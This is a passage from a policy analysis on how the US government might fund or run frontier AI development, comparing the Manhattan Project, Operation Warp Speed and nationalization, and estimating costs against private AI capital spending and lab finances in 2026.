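Supporters of a single project can reply that it could run competing teams itself. The Manhattan Project separated uranium by several methods while also making plutonium, because nobody knew which route would produce a bomb in time. This was expensive. According to The Korea Times, the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the uranium and plutonium plants took 80 percent of the project's nearly $2 billion, while the Los Alamos laboratory took 4 percent. A government willing to spend like that might pursue more approaches at once than a company that has to satisfy investors.

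Private companies don't always think internal competition is worthwhile. Google had two large AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and merged them in 2023 to speed up its work. Its models have improved a lot since then, but the company has also spent far more on computing, so it's hard to tell how much the merger helped.

To show that its teams were as good as rival firms, a government project would need a record of successful methods that its own leaders had expected to fail. Other relevant evidence would be how many chips went to unpopular ideas, and whether a team could keep its share for a fixed period even if the director wanted to close it. A direct test would give several teams in one organization and several separate firms the same research problem and equal computing power. If the teams tried as many different methods as the firms and found a good one as quickly, the argument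 from independent attempts would be much weaker. If the teams soon settled on one method and took longer to succeed, the result would support Thierer.

Nobody appears to have run such a test for frontier AI. Until someone does, a government that wants its own project could guard against this risk by leaving at least one capable private lab outside it. The government would then give up exclusive control and some of the pooled chips, both of which attract supporters to a single project.

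## The case for public money and private operation: Operation Warp Speed

A government could also leave every lab private. It would pay for what companies won't build on their own, coordinate their work and clear obstacles, while the companies built and ran everything. People who prefer this arrangement often cite Operation Warp Speed, the U.S. program that helped drug companies produce COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year.

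### Partnership instead of a takeover

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who work on AI governance, forecast soft nationalization, which they considered more realistic than Aschenbrenner's single Project. They expect the US government to increase its control over the labs one measure at a time as its security concerns grow, and to take ownership only as a last resort. They say they don't advocate this outcome.

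They doubt a full takeover partly because companies such as Google and Meta have built their long-term plans around AI, so taking their labs would wipe out shareholder value and provoke a huge legal fight. Officials would also fear ending the competition that put the country ahead. But the main reason for their doubt is that milder measures would probably give the government what it needs. They list thirteen groups of measures, most ranging from light to heavy. Oversight could range from monitoring to permanent government staff inside the labs, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Influence over management could range from advisers to control of the board, and they cite as precedent the government's 2008 intervention in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

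Events since then fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. The ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, was a restriction on customers, which is one of the thirteen groups. But the forecast is little help in predicting speed. A development contract might help a lab move faster, while requiring government approval for every large training run would slow it down, and most of the measures on the list are restrictions.

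In the Washington Examiner, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes an Operation Warp Speed for AI. The government would define the goal, set the tests, fund a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and start-ups, and coordinate computing power and infrastructure. It would also protect the labs from foreign spies. Laye's goal is "AIR-10", an automated machine learning researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one.

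Laye wrote in July 2025 that he was certain such a program would reach its goal within a year. He didn't estimate how much money or how many chips it would need, and his main evidence for the timing seems to be that Warp Speed took about a year. The government never tried his plan, so his prediction wasn't tested. Still, the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic in October 2026 was far less than tenfold.

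Benson Pham's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, in the Hamiltonian Journal, has a more detailed plan. It is modeled on the Second World War, when the government financed factories that private firms ran, and guaranteed to buy what they made. Pham thinks the Genesis Mission has no way to bring in industry on that scale. He would add a National AGI Consortium to coordinate permits, grid connections and shared computing, and to fund research that no single firm would, such as how to evaluate and interpret models. Private firms would hold most of its board seats and match the federal money. The consortium couldn't develop its own AI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

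Much of this design comes from SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American chip companies that split the cost of its $200 million annual budget with the Pentagon. Pham likes that SEMATECH's board voted to stop taking federal money, since this suggests that a partnership needn't become permanent.

The gap in his plan that matters most for speed is that state agencies and utilities control many of the permits and grid connections he wants to hurry along. A federal charter wouldn't by itself give the consortium any power over them. He also hopes to win lasting support in Congress by spreading the benefits among states with large utilities, defense districts and research universities. That might keep the money coming, but it would encourage the lobbying he wants to prevent.

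### How Operation Warp Speed worked

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran Warp Speed. Its chief adviser was Moncef Slaoui, who had spent 30 years in the pharmaceutical industry, and its chief operating officer was General Gus Perna, the head of Army Materiel Command. *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that each product had a designated leader who could quickly approve the next stage and release money for it. Vaccine developers preferred this to the government's usual, more fragmented arrangements.

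The program began by backing several vaccines at once. At the launch, officials talked about finding 14 candidates, according to Inside Defense's *'Warp Speed' vaccine program eyes DOD for logistics muscle*. By August, Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn were planning for eight, two on each of four technologies. In a passage from *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020), quoted in *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, they wrote that advancing eight in parallel would improve the odds of having 300 million doses in the first half of 2021.

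The program publicly backed six vaccine candidates based on three technologies. Two of the technologies had never produced a licensed vaccine. One was messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for cells to make a protein from the virus, and the other uses a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions. The third, which injects the protein itself, was already in use against other diseases. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the office that audits federal programs for Congress, lists what a candidate needed: promising early data, a good chance of starting a large trial by November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

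The companies then overlapped steps they normally take in order. Vaccine trials have three phases, each larger and usually more expensive than the last, so a company tends to study the results of one before it pays for the next. One company told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing its phase 2 data but this time spent three weeks. All six companies still collected early safety data from a small number of people before moving to large trials. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* explains that a government-backed network gave trials of different vaccines common procedures so that officials could compare the results.

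Public money probably mattered most for manufacturing, because companies started making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Let *p* be the chance that a vaccine works, *C* the cost of doses that a company will have to throw away if it doesn't, and *G* the extra profit from being able to sell sooner if it does. A company gains from starting early only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If a vaccine has a 50 percent chance of success and a production run costs $1 billion, making doses early benefits the company only if *G*, the value of selling a few months sooner, is more than $1 billion. For the country, *G* also includes lives saved and businesses reopened. Congress had just approved more than $2 trillion in emergency aid, so the government could sensibly pay for doses it might have to destroy.

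It did this largely through advance purchase commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists or has approval. Many of the contracts were other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard procurement rules and let the two sides negotiate terms to suit the project. GAO found that about $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion committed to vaccines by the end of 2020 was committed through these agreements.

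Officials also used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine makers' orders first. By December 2020 they had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts. Most companies said the ratings helped, but GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) records that the ratings were starting to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson company that made one of the six vaccines, warned that the ratings could lead to unnecessary stockpiling. HHS replied that global demand was the main cause of the shortages.

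Some of the government's most useful help cost little money. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants and used its contacts in state and local government to help manufacturers get permits. Program officials asked for 16 Defense Department staff to do quality control at two factories until the factories could hire their own. They also worked with the State Department to speed up visas for technicians who had to install foreign equipment.

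The dates below come from the two GAO reports, HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* and, for the first two rows, *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether Americans may use a vaccine.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2020 | Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) settle on a vaccine sequence, two days after China shares the virus's genome |
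| March 16 | The first volunteer receives the Moderna vaccine |
| April | HHS awards Moderna $430 million for development |
| May 15 | The government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| July | Pfizer agrees to sell 100 million doses for $1.95 billion and, on July 27, starts its large trial |
| August | The Pentagon orders 100 million doses from Moderna |
| December 11 | The FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use |
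| December 14 | Vaccinations begin |
| December 18 | The FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine |
| January 31, 2021 | Companies have released 63.7 million doses |
| February 27 | The FDA authorizes Janssen's vaccine |
| March 29 | Companies have released 226 million doses |

The Department of Defense's *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process* shows a plan to cut vaccine development and delivery from a typical 73 months to 14. The first vaccine authorization came 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

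Figures for the program's cost differ because they cover different dates and items. According to GAO, the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts the vaccine purchase orders at $29.2 billion. *Global regulatory reforms to promote equitable vaccine access in the next pandemic* cites an estimate of $30 billion for the whole vaccine program, most of it for the mRNA vaccines.

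### What Moderna and Pfizer each needed

Moderna took public money at every stage. The April award paid for trials and scaling up production. In August the Pentagon ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by the end of January, which it did. The government paid Moderna as the company reached milestones, without waiting for authorization. In return, officials could follow the vaccine's progress closely and put their own people in the factories.

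Pfizer took no US money for development. The government agreed to buy 100 million doses at $19.50 each, paying on delivery and only after the FDA authorized the vaccine. If safety or efficacy problems had made Pfizer abandon the vaccine, the government could have ended the agreement at no cost. But officials had no right to watch production in Pfizer's plants. They also failed to get a clause, accepted by the other five companies, that would let another manufacturer take over if Pfizer stopped making the vaccine.

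Including the bonus and the April award, Moderna's first 100 million doses cost about $1.96 billion, almost exactly what Pfizer charged, though they look much cheaper without those payments. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* puts Moderna's research funding from HHS at nearly $1 billion. By that figure, the government paid Moderna more than Pfizer, and paid much of it before knowing whether the vaccine worked.

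Pfizer still got its authorization a week before Moderna. It was rich and had its own factories, so it apparently needed little more than a buyer, while Moderna had never brought a product to market and needed help with nearly everything. But Pfizer also had priority ratings for its supplies, and the German government gave money to its partner BioNTech. Nobody knows how quickly Pfizer would have expanded production without the American order.

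### What the program missed and what it inherited

HHS's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) stated a goal of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021. Slaoui predicted "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020, which BioCentury later judged too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Another version of the fact sheet, with the same title, promised only that the first doses would be available by January.

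By January 31, companies had released 21 percent of the original target of 300 million doses. Two months later they were releasing about 24 million doses a week and would have needed roughly three more weeks to reach the target. That put the program about three months behind schedule, a modest delay for a vaccine that normally takes years. But even a well-funded program with priority over supplies couldn't expand production as fast as its leaders had promised.

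Administering the doses was a separate problem. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* reports that by mid-January the states had received 31 million doses and given 12 million. State officials often didn't know how many doses would arrive or when. Of the $340 million in federal money set aside to help states prepare, $140 million wasn't due until December 15, the day after vaccinations began. A Warp Speed for AI could go wrong in the same way if it bought chips before there was electricity to run them.

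Counting from January 2020 also leaves out much of the work. *How Did We Get Here* traces the mRNA vaccines to 62 years of publicly funded research, though some of the advances it lists came from private companies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to work on mRNA. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to produce a vaccine quickly. The two successful firms had spent years on the technology and had already tested it in people against other diseases. Moderna gave the first volunteer its COVID-19 vaccine two months before Warp Speed began.

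Operation Warp Speed sped up testing and manufacturing for a technology that was nearly ready. It would be wrong to expect the same speedup where scientists still have to make the central discovery. Warp Speed is a fair model for AGI if AGI needs only more chips and some refinement, but if it needs a new idea, the decades of mRNA research are a better guide to how long it might take.

Several critics think the government bargained badly. Ramachandran (2023), in *If Left Unchecked*, describes Moderna's plan to raise the vaccine's price by nearly 400 percent after billions in public funding. Morten (2023), in *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine*, recommends tougher contracts and a nonprofit public developer. *Global regulatory reforms to promote equitable vaccine access in the next pandemic* argues that the program gave companies effective monopolies and shut out capable manufacturers in poorer countries.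 Officials may have had to accept such terms to get the companies' cooperation quickly, but a government that subsidized AI labs in a hurry could end up with equally few rights over what the labs build.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Kendall Hoyt, who studies vaccine development, thinks a program like Warp Speed can be useful when a problem is urgent and ordinary markets can't solve it. Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* reports that she and her co-authors would apply the approach to removing carbon from the air, because it offers little profit. For Alzheimer's disease, which already attracts companies and public funding, they would borrow only parts of the approach, such as rewards for success and faster trials. Frontier AI looks more like Alzheimer's research in this respect. But how much of the approach suits AI differs for models, data centers and security,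 and depends on four things that made Warp Speed possible.

Warp Speed was buying a defined product, a set number of vaccine doses against a single virus. Nobody can write such an order for AGI. Laye concedes that the term is hard to define and chose AIR-10 partly for that reason, but to tell whether AI is progressing ten times faster than usual, people would first have to agree on what is usual. Models also go out of date. A dose ordered in July was still useful in January, but a model that led the field when the government ordered it might be well behind by the time it arrived.

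A data center contract can specify the site, power capacity and completion date. A security contract can require guarded buildings, vetted staff and tamper-resistant hardware. Safety research is harder to contract for because the government can't specify the solution in advance, though it can pay people to look for ways to make advanced models reliable.

The FDA gave vaccine makers a clear standard for success. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* explains that before some government-backed trials finished, the agency reviewed what they would measure, so that a successful result would support approval. The first two vaccines then proved about 95 percent effective in trials.

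Frontier models have no equivalent of the FDA. According to CNAS (2025), a security think tank, technical expertise in advanced AI is still concentrated in a handful of companies, and the government is trying to catch up. The companies best able to write a test for these models would therefore be those paid for passing it. The US government could hire independent experts or borrow from Britain's AI Security Institute, but it would have to do so before signing contracts that depended on the test results.

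Data centers don't have this problem, because engineers can measure how much power and computing a site delivers. Security tests are less conclusive. If hired hackers steal a model, the defenses have failed, but if they can't, a foreign intelligence service still might. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants federal agencies to make AI assurance and security a research priority, which might in time produce better tests for both security and safety.

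A drug company that built a factory before knowing whether its vaccine worked risked having no use for it. AI labs take large risks too, but investors already pay for their chips before the next model exists, and customers are waiting to use it. Pham's essay cites OpenAI's projection that it would spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029, nearly four times the estimated cost of Warp Speed. A federal promise to buy frontier models might mostly pay for work the labs would do anyway.

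Data centers also have plenty of customers, but they may lack someone to pay for transmission lines and power plants that several companies would share, since each company would prefer the others to pay. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) proposed "Special Compute Zones", where public and private money would fund energy infrastructure and companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts. Five gigawatts is about 35 times the power of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier rough calculation.

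Market incentives look weakest for security. IFP argues that a lab that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind its rivals. If China stole a model, much of the damage would fall on the United States rather than the lab, so the lab has too little reason to prevent the theft. In a separate piece on emerging technology, IFP says private incentives to prevent misuse of AI could also be far too weak given the risk to the public.

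An advance purchase commitment could work well here. The government might promise to rent computing for ten years from any data center that met a strict security standard, as it promised to buy vaccines that the FDA authorized. This would reward companies for building secure sites without requiring officials to guess which lab will have the best model. The security standard would still need to be hard to meet through paperwork alone.

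Vaccine officials could see where production was likely to stall. Too few plants could fill and seal vials, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive in less than a week. Money, priority ratings and extra staff could all help with these kinds of shortages.

A frontier lab has a similar problem when it lacks chips, but not when it lacks a good research idea. Data centers are the closest parallel to the vaccine case. Pham cites waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in some places. A priority rating could get a site its transformers sooner, but it couldn't resolve a state permit dispute or local opposition to a power line. The Army Corps of Engineers' help with permits is a useful precedent, but it involved factories, many of them already built, rather than campuses that use as much electricity as a city.

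Lab security depends heavily on people who know how foreign spies work. The government employs many such experts and could lend them to labs, much as the Pentagon lent quality inspectors to vaccine plants. Officials would find it much harder to identify a single shortage in safety research, because researchers disagree about which problems to solve first.

### Public help for companies that already have money

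An opponent of public funding can argue that AI labs are in Pfizer's position or a better one. They have capital, and unlike Pfizer's vaccine in 2020, their product is already on sale. If Pfizer needed no public money to develop its vaccine, it's hard to see why Google would need any to develop its next model. This objection seems right for the models themselves, at least while investors keep funding the labs. It would be weaker if they stopped, because a public purchase commitment could then keep a lab going through a bad year, as milestone payments did for Moderna.

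Supporters reply that private money hasn't solved the problems of power, permits and security. This is a good argument for government action, but only partly for government spending. A company that can afford a power plant may still wait years for permission to connect it, and the remedy is to change the rules or decide faster. Shared transmission lines are a better use of public money, because no single company benefits enough to pay for them.

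Security is the best candidate for public funding, but funding it might not speed up any lab. Vetting staff and restricting access to a model take up researchers' time even if the government pays. If the government required the same precautions from every leading American lab and covered the cost, no lab would fall behind its domestic rivals by complying. American labs might still lose some time to China, but their models would be harder to steal.

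The government could fairly judge a Warp Speed for data centers by comparing how long similar sites took to start running inside and outside the program. Opening a site on federal land with federal support wouldn't be enough to count as success, since the company might have built it just as quickly elsewhere.

Because Pfizer had not taken development money, officials couldn't get inspectors into its plants or secure the right to hand production to someone else. AI labs with plenty of private capital could refuse similar terms. The government could still impose conditions by law or through the measures Cheng and Katzke describe, but its money alone would probably not buy much say over what the labs train or when they release it. People who want a government project mainly for speed might accept that, but those who want elected officials to command the technology would not.

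## Whether a government could pay as much as private investors do

A government that wanted to decide what the labs build would probably have to pay most of the cost itself. People who think a government could afford this often point to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. How large those programs were compared with private AI spending depends mostly on how one converts their cost into today's money.

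### The Manhattan Project and Apollo in today's money

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion over five fiscal years ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) and that of Apollo at $19.4 billion over fourteen ($98 billion in 2008 dollars). Prices have risen by about half since 2008, so the Manhattan Project would cost around $33 billion today. Anthropic raised more than twice that when it went public in November 2026.

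But the economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so adjusting only for inflation understates how much the country was giving up. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Apollo cost $3.0 billion in its peak year, fiscal 1966. The same comparison has no dollar figure for the Manhattan Project's peak year, but 0.4 percent of GDP in the mid-1940s was about $0.9 billion.

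Apollo's cost is sometimes given as 0.8 percent of GDP instead. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses that figure because it counts all of NASA's spending at the time, not just the moon program. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's 1966 funding at $4.5 billion, or only about 0.6 percent of GDP. That figure probably leaves out part of the agency's budget, since NASA's total outlays that year were about $5.9 billion, or nearly 0.8 percent.

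Berg and Ho applied these shares to the US economy of 2025 and got $122 billion a year for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and $244 billion for one on the scale of NASA. Both figures imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion. If GDP has since grown by 5 percent in dollar terms, to about $32 trillion, the 2026 equivalents are $128 billion and $256 billion.

### What private companies spend

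After their third-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were planning a combined $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The midpoint is about 2.3 percent of US GDP and nearly six times the Manhattan equivalent.

This overstates the private effort, because the companies build all over the world and not everything they build is for AI. About a third of Amazon's capex in the third quarter went to parts of the company other than its cloud business. The same problem affects the first-quarter figure in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026), which is that these four companies and Oracle spent about $150 billion, equivalent to about 2 percent of GDP.

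Epoch AI counts investment by every company, but only inside the United States. Its *Economic impact of AI* reports that data centers, computers and networking equipment took 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice their earlier share. Much of that is ordinary business computing. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) attributes about 0.8 percent of GDP to AI. This is the fairest number to compare with the historical projects, and it is twice the Manhattan Project's peak and equal to NASA's peak.

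The 0.8 percent is an estimate, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending to the present and counts any spending above it as AI spending. If companies have cut their other computer purchases to pay for AI, the estimate is too low. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists have the same trouble measuring how much AI adds to growth, and that they also have to allow for imported equipment. Imports matter less here, because a government project would have to pay for its chips wherever they came from.

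The estimate is also from early in the year, and the four companies' quarterly capital spending rose by more than half between the first quarter and the third. If AI investment in the United States grew at the same rate, it reached about 1.2 percent of GDP by the autumn.

The table uses a GDP of $32 trillion and the midpoint of the companies' planned spending. The row for their American capex assumes that 70 percent of the spending is in the United States, the proportion Epoch AI uses for networking equipment.

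| Spending | Share of US GDP | Annual amount at 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo alone, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.8% | $256 billion |
| AI infrastructure in the US, first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | $256 billion |
| All computing infrastructure in the US, same quarter | 1.4% | $448 billion |
| Four companies' 2026 capex, US part | 1.6% | $511 billion |
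| Four companies' 2026 capex, worldwide | 2.3% | $730 billion |

These amounts can't simply be added to what the labs spend, because a total of capex, rent and fundraising could count the same chip three times. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Many of the contracts are with Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon, whose capex already includes chips that Anthropic will pay rent on for years. Some of the money also returns to the companies that supplied it, because Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were also due to take part in a $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares.

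Matching the labs would take less money than matching their suppliers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It also described worldwide AI capital spending in May 2026 as approaching $1 trillion a year. If the three labs accounted for the same share of new spending, they would need $200 billion to $300 billion a year, or roughly $65 billion to $100 billion each. Their share has probably grown since 2025, so these figures may be low. Even so, the government could plausibly match one leading lab for a smaller share of GDP than the Manhattan Project took. Matching all three would take about the share that NASA once did.

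Investors have shown they will supply sums of this size. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $86 billion in the summer, though it will presumably spend some of that on its rocket business. Together, the two share sales raised more than a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost in a year.

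### What the federal government spends now

The Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology* puts all federal research and development, including defense, space and medicine, at about $200 billion in the last fiscal year, or 3 percent of the federal budget. An AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost almost two-thirds of that amount, and one on the scale of NASA would cost more than all of it.

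The Energy Department's computing research program, which pays for many of the national laboratories' supercomputers, has received about $1 billion a year in recent budgets. The four big technology companies together spend that much in about half a day. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, but most of that was for drones and other unmanned vehicles rather than for training models.

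Defense is the only program Congress funds each year that is large enough to absorb a project on this scale. Congress could cover $128 billion by diverting about an eighth of the roughly $1 trillion defense budget, though the armed services and their contractors would fight hard to stop that.

The same share of GDP can also be a different share of the budget. The Manhattan Project took only 1 percent of federal outlays at its peak because the government was also paying for a world war. Today, the project's share of GDP would be about 2 percent of the budget, and NASA's would be nearly 4 percent. Apollo, at 2.2 percent of outlays, is closer to what Congress would face now.

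Federal spending on research and development reached almost 2 percent of GDP in 1964, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The same share today would be about $640 billion a year, more than the four companies' capital spending in the United States and over three times the current federal research budget. To reach it, Congress would have to reverse a decline in that share that has lasted for most of the past sixty years.

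### What a takeover would do to a lab's income

A nationalized lab would have models and staff from the first day, but it could lose both of its sources of money, investors and customers. It would no longer have shares to sell to investors. Foreign companies might hesitate to send their data to an arm of the US government, and the government might turn customers away on security grounds, as it did when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

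Anthropic's accounts make a rough estimate possible. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, according to Gulf News, and Observer reports an operating margin of minus 3 percent, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. At that pace, a full year would bring in $68 billion and cost $70 billion. (Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but most of that was an accounting charge caused by its own rising valuation, and the state would not have to replace it.) If the lab lost a share *s* of its revenue, the shortfall would be

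70 − 68(1 − *s*) billion dollars a year.

The state would also have to replace the money investors were putting in for growth. If the $81 billion from the flotation would have lasted three years, that comes to $27 billion a year.

| Share of revenue lost | Shortfall at current size | Shortfall including growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $29 billion |
| A quarter | $19 billion | $46 billion |
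| Half | $36 billion | $63 billion |
| All | $70 billion | $97 billion |

The calculation slightly overstates costs by treating them as fixed. A lab with fewer customers would use less electricity and need fewer salespeople. But it would still owe rent on its chips, and a government that wanted speed would use the spare chips for research rather than return them.

The bill would also grow. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, which leaves about $380 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. Anthropic is presumably counting on much higher revenue to pay for this. A government that drove the customers away would owe nearly the equivalent of a Manhattan Project every year for one lab's computing.

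The result is very different for other versions of the project. An agency that started from nothing would have no customers to lose, but it would pay the full cost from the beginning. In a partnership, the labs would keep their revenue and investors, so public money could add to private funding instead of replacing it. Google DeepMind would be especially awkward to nationalize because Alphabet's advertising and cloud businesses help fund it, and the state would not get that income if it took only the lab.

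Compensating the owners would add to these costs, and Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

The state's one financial advantage would be that it can borrow more cheaply. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines $34.5 billion of loans for chips that Anthropic leases. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover much of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt carries 5.75 percent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and would also be repaid last in a default, carries 8.5 percent. A federal guarantee might lower both rates, but even a cut of two percentage points on $50 billion of debt would save only $1 billion a year, a small fraction of the shortfalls above. Cheap credit would be more useful in a partnership, where revenue from customers could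 still repay the loans.

### How durable the private money is

All of this assumes that private investors keep paying. Capital spending at the five largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70 percent a year, and their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, by about 23 percent. On those trends, Epoch AI expected capital spending to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

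On Epoch's trend, Alphabet's spending would exceed the money it took in from early 2027, and Meta's would do so from the third quarter of 2027. Fitzgerald found that both companies, along with Amazon, already spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. A single quarter can be unrepresentative, and a European fine accounted for part of Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies he follows still took in $62 billion more than they spent, although that surplus was 70 percent smaller than a year before.

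The companies have filled the gap with money from outside investors. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion. The five cloud companies also sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that their capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and leave them $163 billion short of cash. Investors would then have to supply more in a year than the Manhattan Project would cost if it took the same share of GDP today.

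Shareholders have become nervous about AI spending. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in late October, after it reported slower growth in advertising and kept its spending plans, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. Advertising has paid for much of Alphabet's AI work, and chatbots are starting to compete with search.

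Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, and lenders later provided nearly all of the $50 billion. This is good evidence that investors will back a lab well ahead of its income. But most of the debt depends on promises from Broadcom and Google to cover losses, and Google now has less spare cash to back such promises. If a lab failed because AI spending had collapsed everywhere, its guarantors would be in trouble at the same time.

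Anthropic's flotation suggests that the collapse hasn't started. Its shares rose 17 percent on their first day, while the Nasdaq index fell more than 2 percent. Private investors were still investing in late 2026, though more selectively than in the summer.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders doubt that the two labs will ever make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and Chinese and open-source competitors give away similar ones. If investors stop funding the companies and they fail, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn their research teams into something like national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities.

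The plan is financially attractive because a failed company costs far less to buy than one worth $1.75 trillion. A crash would also make it easier to match the private sector, because private spending would be lower and there would probably be a lot of cheap chips for sale. The staff might also have fewer better-paid jobs to go to.

But Schneier and Sanders aren't trying to match private spending. They name no budget, though they point out that Congress already manages about $200 billion of research. They would limit the computing power used for training according to its cost and public benefit, and would pay researchers in line with the civil service. That might keep a public lab near the front of the field if every private lab had failed, but if Google survived on its advertising income, it could outspend the public labs and hire their best people. The plan makes most sense as a way to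 preserve useful organizations after a crash.

### Borrowing the money and voting for it

The US government could borrow enough for a very large project. It borrows nearly $2 trillion a year, so an AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would add about 7 percent to that, and one on the scale of NASA about 13 percent. Investors might demand slightly higher interest on federal debt, but they would be unlikely to refuse to lend. The government can keep borrowing even after investors lose faith in AI, because it repays its lenders from taxes.

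Getting Congress to approve the money would be harder. The Manhattan Project avoided this problem through secrecy. Officials initially expected it to cost about $148 million through 1944, but it cost almost fifteen times that. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a "blank check", while they "remained completely in the dark" about the work. An AI project would be too expensive to hide, so Apollo is the better precedent. Congress funded Apollo openly, but only after the Soviet Union had put the first human in space.

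The third case in that comparison, the energy research programs of the 1970s, is less encouraging. The programs peaked at only 0.1 percent of GDP, even though President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". That share of GDP would be about $32 billion today, a little less than Anthropic would need to stay at its current size if it lost half its revenue.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, and the government was the customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it depended on private companies wanting the results. AI has features of both. Many members of Congress would see a race with China to build a particular system as similar to Apollo. A program to build models used mostly by businesses would look more like energy research, and members would ask why the businesses shouldn't pay for it.

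An emergency could lead Congress to approve the money quickly. In October 2008 it approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system, four days after the House voted the plan down. But that took a single vote, and a frontier AI project would need large sums every year. Funding for the atomic bomb, Apollo and energy research fell quickly after it peaked, while some of Anthropic's commitments run until 2045. A government that took over the lab would therefore have to persuade one Congress after another to keep paying, or bring back enough customers that the lab no longer needed the money.

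## How long public money takes to become a working data center

Congress can't put money into a data center on the day it votes, even if it is willing to fund one. An agency has to plan the project, get it into the president's budget, wait for Congress to act and then award a contract. Most of this normally happens before anyone clears land.

### From an agency's plan to a signed contract

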